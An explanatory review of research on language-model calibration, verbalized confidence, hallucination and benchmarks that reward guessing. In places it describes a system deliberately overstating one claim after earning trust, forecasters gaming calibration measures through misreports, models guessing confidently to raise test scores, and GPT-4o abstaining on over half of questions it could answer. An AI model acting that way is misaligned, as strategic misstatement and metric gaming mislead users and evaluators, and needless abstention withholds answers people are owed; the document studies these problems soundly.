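# Calibration and honest expression of uncertainty by language models

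## What does it mean for a model's confidence to match its evidence?

A language model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The idea comes from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Calibration matters in language models because people use them to answer questions, and a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

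Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One wrong answer at 90% confidence does not show that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated model should be wrong on about one in ten answers at that confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the definition as a formula:

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

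Given 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, in other words, 80 should be correct. No real system satisfies this exactly, and no finite test could confirm it, because confidence can take any value and most exact values will turn up once or never. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

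| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

This model is a little underconfident at the bottom and overconfident above that. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09

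*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) uses a closely related measure, the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which needs no weights because every bin holds the same number of answers.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. In the table, 69 of the 100 answers are correct, so a model that gave every answer 69% confidence would have an ECE of zero. But its scores would lack discrimination, meaning they wouldn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 69% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, and the model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.64.

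*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) compared GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, with an older question-answering system called DPR-BERT. Their average accuracy on one set of questions was similar. But among the 10% of answers each system was most confident in, GPT-3 got 83.1% right and DPR-BERT only 60.1%. Anyone who acted only on the most confident answers would have been much better off with GPT-3.

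The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.210, slightly better than the 0.214 for the uninformative model that always gives 69%, even though the uninformative model has a much better ECE.

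The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct and the model reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model's report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when p equals q, so shading the report up or down makes the expected score worse. This makes proper scoring rules attractive as training targets. Because the first term is fixed, even a good forecaster can have a poor-looking score. For example, predicting 50% on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25.

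ECE is not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes score much better by misreporting. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each event, with the probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them truthfully, almost every report is a different number. Almost every group then contains a single event, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is one third or more. A forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always reports 50% gets an ECE close to zero, and it gets closer as the number of events grows. Wider bins do not remove the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues found that constant guessing scored better than reporting the true probabilities on every calibration measure then known, and they built a new measure that true probabilities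 do minimise.

That repair works when all the forecasts are in before any outcome is known. When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can manipulate the record. Suppose 100 coin tosses, each forecast at 50%, produce 53 heads. The forecaster then assigns 50% to six later events that are certain not to happen. The record now shows 53 hits in 106 forecasts, which is perfect calibration achieved through six deliberate misreports. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that in this setting no measure can both fully reward truthful reporting and distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though approximate versions are possible. An ECE figure for a language model is therefore weak evidence on its own and should come with a Brier score or a measure of discrimination.

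### The probability of words and the probability of claims

All of these measures need a number for the model's confidence, and it is not obvious where to get one. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Lin and colleagues point out that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to word a claim, which is different from uncertainty about whether the claim is true.

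A model's probability for a single answer can be split across several wordings. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 40% to "Canberra", 35% to "It's Canberra" and 20% to "The capital is Canberra", which add up to 95% for the same answer. Adding up the paraphrases is feasible for a short fact, but a paragraph about the causes of a war has far too many, and it isn't clear what counts as one. Even a complete sum would only give the probability that the model produces the claim, which can be high even when the claim is false, as with a popular misconception.

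Multiple-choice tests avoid the paraphrase problem, since the model only has to choose among the letters A to D. For open questions, researchers have tried verbalized confidence, where the model writes a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". They have also shown the model a proposed answer, asked whether it is correct, and measured the probability the model assigns to the word "true", which is called P(True). Another measure, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer, predicted before any answer is proposed. Two papers from 2022 tested these methods. A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know".

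### Calibration, honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, distinguishes honesty from calibration. It defines a system as truthful if the things it states are true, and honest if it states only things it believes. Calibration differs from both. A system that believed everything with 99% certainty, and reported 99% each time, would be honest but badly calibrated. A system that put 60% on claims that always turned out right would state no falsehoods but would still be underconfident. Lin and colleagues note that a model could also be calibrated but dishonest, if it copied the confidence of a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

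*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measures this last gap. It distinguishes factual calibration, where confidence matches correctness, from faithful calibration, where a model's wording matches its internal confidence. The same wording can be too bold by one standard and too hesitant by the other. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 11% right. The wording of its reasoning steps scored 0.55 on a scale of decisiveness from 0 to 1, which looks much too bold for that accuracy (though accuracy concerns final answers and decisiveness the steps before them). Yet three estimates of its internal confidence in those steps were higher, at 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82, so by the faithful standard its wording was too hesitant.

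The spread between those estimates is itself a problem, because it leaves open how hesitant the wording is. One could also object that decisiveness is judged by human readers, and that a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its confidence is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when using it, which they estimated by sampling more answers and counting contradictions. For GPT-5, this average differed from the confidence behind new sentences by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. So if models do give hedging phrases their own meanings, those meanings change with the subject.

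Evans and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably determine what an arbitrary system believes, and they worried that a rule requiring only honesty would favour systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods. They therefore wanted a standard that outsiders could check against the world. They included being "well-calibrated" in what they call broad truthfulness, along with not misleading people through true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They considered broad truthfulness desirable but too vague to enforce.

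They proposed enforcing a narrower standard, which is that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI could do at the time. Whether the risk of falsehood is unacceptable depends partly on how confident the statement sounds. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true might still fail if its wording suggested far more certainty than that. A system in doubt can avoid negligence by declining to answer or by noting the doubt.

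Later in *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues credit GPT-3 with "impressive results both on accuracy and calibration" on standardised tests. Their source, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, does not support the claim about calibration. In that paper, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on 57 subjects and called it uncalibrated. Evans and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between confidence and accuracy across subjects, but a high correlation does not show that the two match. A model whose confidence was always 20 points above its accuracy would have a correlation of 1. The 0.81 came from prompts with a few worked examples, and even then GPT-3's average confidence was off by up to 14 points in some subjects. Without examples, the gap reached 24 points. In one case, GPT-3 gave 97.5% to the answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, when they contain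 46, in 23 pairs.

### Disputed questions and the problem of caveats

A standard that forbids claims likely to be false needs somebody to judge what is likely, and reasonable people disagree on some questions. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. They suggest that evaluators who cannot settle such a question should consider how confidently the claim is made. A flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent, but the same view would be acceptable if the system presented it as a reading of the evidence that many people dispute. Under their proposal, a system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They allow this because the evaluators may be wrong, and a rule against dissent would stop anyone from finding that out.

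A claim is "unconfident", in the sense used here, if the speaker encourages the listener to consult other sources. A probabilistic claim can still be confident. An example is the claim that, all relevant evidence considered, God is exactly 72% likely to exist. The number expresses uncertainty, but the wording implies that there is no point in looking further. Evaluators could find the claim negligent because 72% is too high or too low. Lowering confidence in this sense always makes a charge of negligence less likely, because the listener is encouraged to look elsewhere. Calibration measures check only the number, so they can't distinguish a 50% based on a thousand coin tosses from a 50% based on nothing.

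Evans and colleagues consider the objection that developers would play safe by adding caveats to every statement, much as companies bury customers in terms of service. They reply that people see terms of service once but would see caveats all the time, and would find them so irritating that they would choose systems that used fewer. Users who care about trustworthiness would have a further reason to choose those systems, because a claim without a caveat has to be closer to the truth to pass evaluation, and readers can take an occasional caveat as a sign that a statement is unusually doubtful.

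The second part of this reply is stronger than the appeal to the market. A model that hedges everything equally has no discrimination, and this can be measured. Market pressure could also remove caveats that ought to be there, because users notice an irritating caveat at once but often cannot notice a missing one. *Truthful AI* itself argues in a later section that market forces will probably undersupply truthfulness, partly because consumers cannot detect every violation.

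### Ten statements at 90%

Evans and colleagues recommend testing systems for calibration because it can reveal errors in probability estimates that would be too small to count as negligent falsehoods. But they warn against relying on it alone. In a footnote, they describe a system that assigns 90% probability to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated because nine of the ten are true, even though it gave the clearly false statement the same probability as the others.

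The Brier score penalizes all ten statements. Each true statement adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. A speaker who knew which statement was false could have scored 0 by giving 100% to the nine true statements and 0% to the false one. Instead, the listener is slightly misled about the nine and badly misled about the tenth. The false statement also improves the calibration figure, because the nine true statements alone, each at 90%, would have had a calibration error of 0.10, and adding the false one reduces it to zero.

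A proper scoring rule does not fully ensure that confidence matches the evidence for each claim either, because it too is an average. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions with perfect calibration, 100 of them at 90% confidence. It then makes one more claim at 90%, although all its evidence indicates that the claim is false. Accuracy in the 90% group falls from 90% to 89.1%. The ECE rises by about 0.001, and the Brier score by less than that. No evaluator would notice, and the system, or whoever built it, can choose which claim to overstate. Evans and colleagues compare it to a person who is carefully accurate for years to win trust and then tells one lie when the stakes are high.

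This is the main reason they want evaluators to judge single statements as well as averages. For probabilities, they sketch a test that compares a system's answer with the evaluators' own estimate and with that of a benchmark group of AI systems. A system whose probability falls between the two estimates has beaten the benchmark and is not negligent. If the evaluators put the false claim at 1% and the benchmark systems put it at 5%, a stated 90% is far outside that range, however good the system's record on the other thousand claims. They also suggest searching for a system's worst falsehoods, then asking follow-up questions to see whether it corrects or defends them.

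## Can models tell when they are likely to be wrong, and say so?

Two papers from 2022 found that, under favourable conditions, language models could to some extent tell when they were likely to be wrong and say so. The models they tested are now several generations old, but researchers still use the papers' methods. Studies from 2026 have also examined what a model's confidence tracks.

### Judging answers

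In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of their experiments used pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text. They began with multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a letter, and used the probability it gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests in this format, including some that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen answer in full.

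A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question just by comparing the options. To test whether models could also judge each option independently, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model was biased against choosing "none of the above", and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. Good calibration on multiple-choice tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise when every answer it has considered is wrong.

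For open questions they used P(True), the probability a model assigned to "true" when asked whether an answer it had just given was true or false. This worked poorly without solved examples, and P(True) was typically close to 50%. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are ones it rates as plausible.

Results improved when the model was shown five of its own answers before judging one of them. For example, if the question was about the third US president, it might be shown Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and then have to judge whether Monroe is correct. Showing these answers helped a lot with short answers and less with code and worked maths problems. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Answers with a P(True) above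 50% were substantially more accurate than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

### Predicting success before answering

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked them. A question with 20 correct answers appeared in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", so the ideal P(IK) for it was two thirds. They gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict these labels. This target is the chance of a correct answer, which is not quite the same as knowledge. A model asked for a composite number from 1 to 100 could be right about 75% of the time by naming numbers at random.

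The researchers mainly wanted to know whether P(IK) would transfer to new kinds of tasks. They trained one version only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and another on the first four tasks in this table. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
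| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On LAMBADA, the version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606, not far above chance. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%, because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. On arithmetic it separated correct from incorrect answers very well, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated. Broader training improved every score, but on GSM8K the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

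P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches them to produce responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way appeared very miscalibrated, but that a simple correction largely fixed the problem on three tests. The correction divides the raw scores behind a model's probabilities by a number above 1, called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. At the temperature of 2.5 that they used, a 95% probability for one of two options becomes 76%. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this method cannot remove.

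### Putting confidence into words

Most chatbot users see only the model's text, so corrected probabilities don't help them unless the model can also report its confidence. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence level after each answer. They used arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there differ greatly from a person's, so it could not succeed by copying human expressions of doubt.

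Lin and colleagues' test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 types of arithmetic task, subdivided by the number of digits and how the numbers are written. For training, they took 100 questions from each subdivision of the addition and subtraction tasks and recorded GPT-3's answers. The target confidence for every answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that subdivision. If it got 30% of one kind of subtraction right, the target was 30% for all 100 answers, including the correct ones. They acknowledged that these targets can be poor for individual questions. An easy question like 10 × 10 could get a low target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

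They then tested the model on two other sets of questions. "Multi-answer" questions have many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 found these much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training tasks, so a calibrated model would have to be much more confident on them. "Multiply-divide" questions have one correct answer and were slightly harder than the training tasks.

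They compared verbalized confidence with two methods based on token probabilities. One used the probability of the answer itself, without training. The other resembled P(True), with training on whether each answer was correct. A baseline gave every answer the same confidence, chosen to fit the training set. Lower is better throughout:

| Method | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, MAD | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, MAD |
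|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained true/false probability | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Verbalized confidence clearly did best on Multi-answer. Token probabilities are at a disadvantage there, because a model that could name any of dozens of primes gives each one a low probability. But verbalized confidence's Brier score of 0.220 is only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and the model was still underconfident. On Multiply-divide, verbalized confidence came last on both measures, and its calibration error was at least twice that of any other method. The results show that a model can learn to verbalize useful confidence, but not that this is generally better than using token probabilities.

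A later comparison in the same paper gives different scores for "verbalized probability": a Brier score of 0.290 and a MAD of 0.240 on Multi-answer, and 0.127 and 0.106 on Multiply-divide. According to an appendix, the scores differ because the model in the main results wrote numbers, while the model in the later comparison wrote one of five words, each standing for a 20-point range of probability. The model that wrote words did worse on Multi-answer and better on Multiply-divide.

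For the five words, Lin and colleagues used the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which gave very slightly better results than ordered words such as "low" and "medium". The model could evidently learn from the training examples which label went with which answers, and did not need the ordinary meaning of confidence words.

GPT-3 could also do the task without additional training. With 50 randomly chosen examples in its prompt, it was almost as well calibrated as the model trained on more than 2,500. The researchers averaged over the five confidence levels to which the model gave the highest probability, so the figures do not exactly measure the calibration of the confidence levels it would have written.

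### Is the model reporting its own uncertainty?

Lin and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty that it already had, which they regarded as a form of honesty. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so they seemed more likely to draw out an existing sense of difficulty than to teach a new one. Numerical encodings of the questions and answers, taken from a related GPT-3 model, already separated correct answers from incorrect ones reasonably well. GPT-3's verbalized confidence did better than its token probabilities on Multi-answer, so it was not simply copying those probabilities. It also did better on both test sets than a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format, which suggests that GPT-3 did not rely only on such obvious clues.

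The last comparison was close on Multi-answer, where the simple model had a Brier score of 0.297 and GPT-3 had 0.290. A more basic difficulty is that the training targets were success rates for types of question, which an outside observer could also learn from GPT-3's results. A model might do well by recognising the type of question and recalling its usual success rate, without detecting any doubt about the particular answer.

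Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, provide the most direct test of this possibility. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here meant the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

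consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. A model that is confidently wrong has low accuracy but high consistency. For example, if it gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88.

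Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73, but this confidence was read by a probe, a small added component, from the model's internal activity rather than from what it wrote. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from unfamiliar specialties, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was highly confident on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer.

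When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. Because the model computes its answer probabilities in the final layers, this suggests that consistency tracking wasn't merely copying them. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training and carried over to other subjects. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to looking inward, and accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an observer who has watched the model answer similar questions.

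This gives Lin and colleagues partial support. Models can learn to use a signal about their own state, and that signal is what generalises. But it measures how consistently a model gives an answer, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Consistency may also help explain why P(True) improved when models were given five of their own answers, which showed how much those answers varied. But it cannot easily explain GPT-3's success on Multi-answer, because a model that names a different prime each time is inconsistent but correct. It is unclear what GPT-3 was using there.

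Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 points higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did. P(IK) therefore seemed to mostly reflect how hard a question was for models in general.

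Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, repeated the comparison with probes on three newer models. Overall, a probe on a model's own internal activity predicted that model's success no better than the best probe on another model's activity. But the models' successes and failures matched on about 75 to 80% of questions, which could hide any private knowledge. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics, the subject Lin and colleagues had used. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In the self-prediction tests it examined, a simple probe given only an encoding of the input did as well as the model itself.

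### Where stated confidence comes from

Even if a model has little private knowledge of its accuracy, its stated confidence could still reflect its internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the confidence ratings that models give without special training, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break just after an answer, it has processed the question and the answer but not the later request for a confidence rating. If the activity at that point determines the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before processing the request.

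The experiments suggest that activity at the line break influences the model's later confidence rating. Adding activity typical of high-confidence answers there raised the rating, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Copying the activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the question and answer had not changed. The activity helped to predict ratings even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probabilities. Other interventions at the line break had only partial effects, so this is probably one of several ways the model arrives at a rating.

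Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models also act on their confidence. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, corrected with a temperature as in the 2022 work, and then asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step verbal scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". The verbal ratings were much less informative:

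| Model | ECE, verbalized | ECE, token (raw) | ECE, token (corrected) | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

The calibration errors make token probabilities look better than they should against verbalized confidence, because only the token probabilities were corrected. Without correction, verbalized confidence was the better calibrated of the two in three of the four models, and correcting it as well reduced its error to 0.032 or less. However, its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones was close to chance, and this kind of correction cannot improve that.

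The researchers then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Both kinds of confidence, measured beforehand, helped predict which questions each model would decline. For GPT-4o, a statistical model based on question difficulty and similar factors scored 0.044 on a scale of fit from 0 to 1. Adding token confidence raised this to 0.153, adding verbalized confidence instead raised it to 0.148, and adding both raised it to 0.215. So a model's verbal rating helps predict whether it will abstain, beyond what its token probabilities predict, even though the rating is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

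To test whether Gemma's internal activity affects its decision to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues altered that activity while the model decided. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed the activity towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the activity affects the decision, but it may partly represent a tendency to answer rather than confidence alone, because the researchers derived the pattern by comparing cases where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with cases where it did not.

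Gemma's internal activity just before answering was only modestly related to whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.59 at best. Any information about correctness that it added to the two confidence measures did not help predict when Gemma would abstain. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that models struggle to detect their confident errors.

A model that abstains based on such a signal can lose many correct answers for a small gain in accuracy. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. But GPT-4o was also too cautious when it was explicitly told to answer only above a given level of confidence. When that level was 46%, it still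 abstained on about half the questions where its corrected token confidence was 80%.

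## Why do models answer confidently when they do not know?

Models often answer confidently even when they have some signal that they are likely to be wrong. Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and three colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to two causes. Pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

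### Errors from pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid text with the simpler-looking task of recognising it. Any language model can be used to attempt recognition, by counting a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that if a model imitates its training text closely enough but is bad at recognising valid text in this way, it must also generate errors.

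Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the recognition test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model imitates, and half consists of random errors. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the text it imitates.

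The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the recognition test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that weight. Below the threshold, a calibrated model must produce texts about as often as they really occur. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the total probability of this output, and the rest must be errors.

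Suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often in some kind of text, but a model's training sample covered only 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364,000 possible false statements and 2,000 valid ones, counting one "I don't know" per person. The model misclassifies the true birthdays of the 200 people, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 10%. It produces the 800 birthdays in its training sample 80% of the time, which is also how often they occur, so δ is zero. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 0.1 − 2,000/364,000, or about 19.5%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses the birthdays of a fifth of the people and those guesses are nearly always wrong.

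The model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" for the 200 people. But the text it imitates gives their birthdays, so the model would then produce texts above the threshold 100% of the time instead of 80%. δ would be 0.2, and the inequality would no longer require any errors. Pretraining works against this solution because, whenever δ is not zero, the model could imitate the text better by scaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold up or down.

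The result therefore applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, but not to systems that abstain because of later training or added software. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database and a calculator that answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise reply "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that abstains is "miscalibrated" only in the sense that it does not imitate its training text. If it stated its confidence, that confidence could still match its accuracy.

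### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has seen belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

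Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The 2025 version adds prompts and abstention. It also subtracts δ and two corrections. The larger correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

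Some hallucinations need a different explanation. As the theory would suggest, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data. But models are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though real ones also tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at representing this kind of information. They give a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models process tokens rather than letters, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer.

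### Tests that reward guessing

Training after pretraining could in principle remove most hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than answering "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365 instead of 0.

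"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to requests from real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing factual errors might get 5 or 6.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that a model can rank higher than another on accuracy while giving more than three times as many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest.

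Test scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release. They can also affect models directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that developers also use some benchmarks, such as the school maths problems in GSM8K, for reinforcement learning. If only the right number earns a reward, a model gains nothing by declining to answer, and the habit of always answering can carry over to tasks where it should decline.

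### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. Abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance is worth −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good.

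School exams have long penalized wrong answers, and so have researchers studying hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, because otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and different models will score best under different penalties. They also propose adding penalties to the mainstream benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if caution lowers their models' scores everywhere else.

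They tried this on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table gives average scores per question:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
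| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

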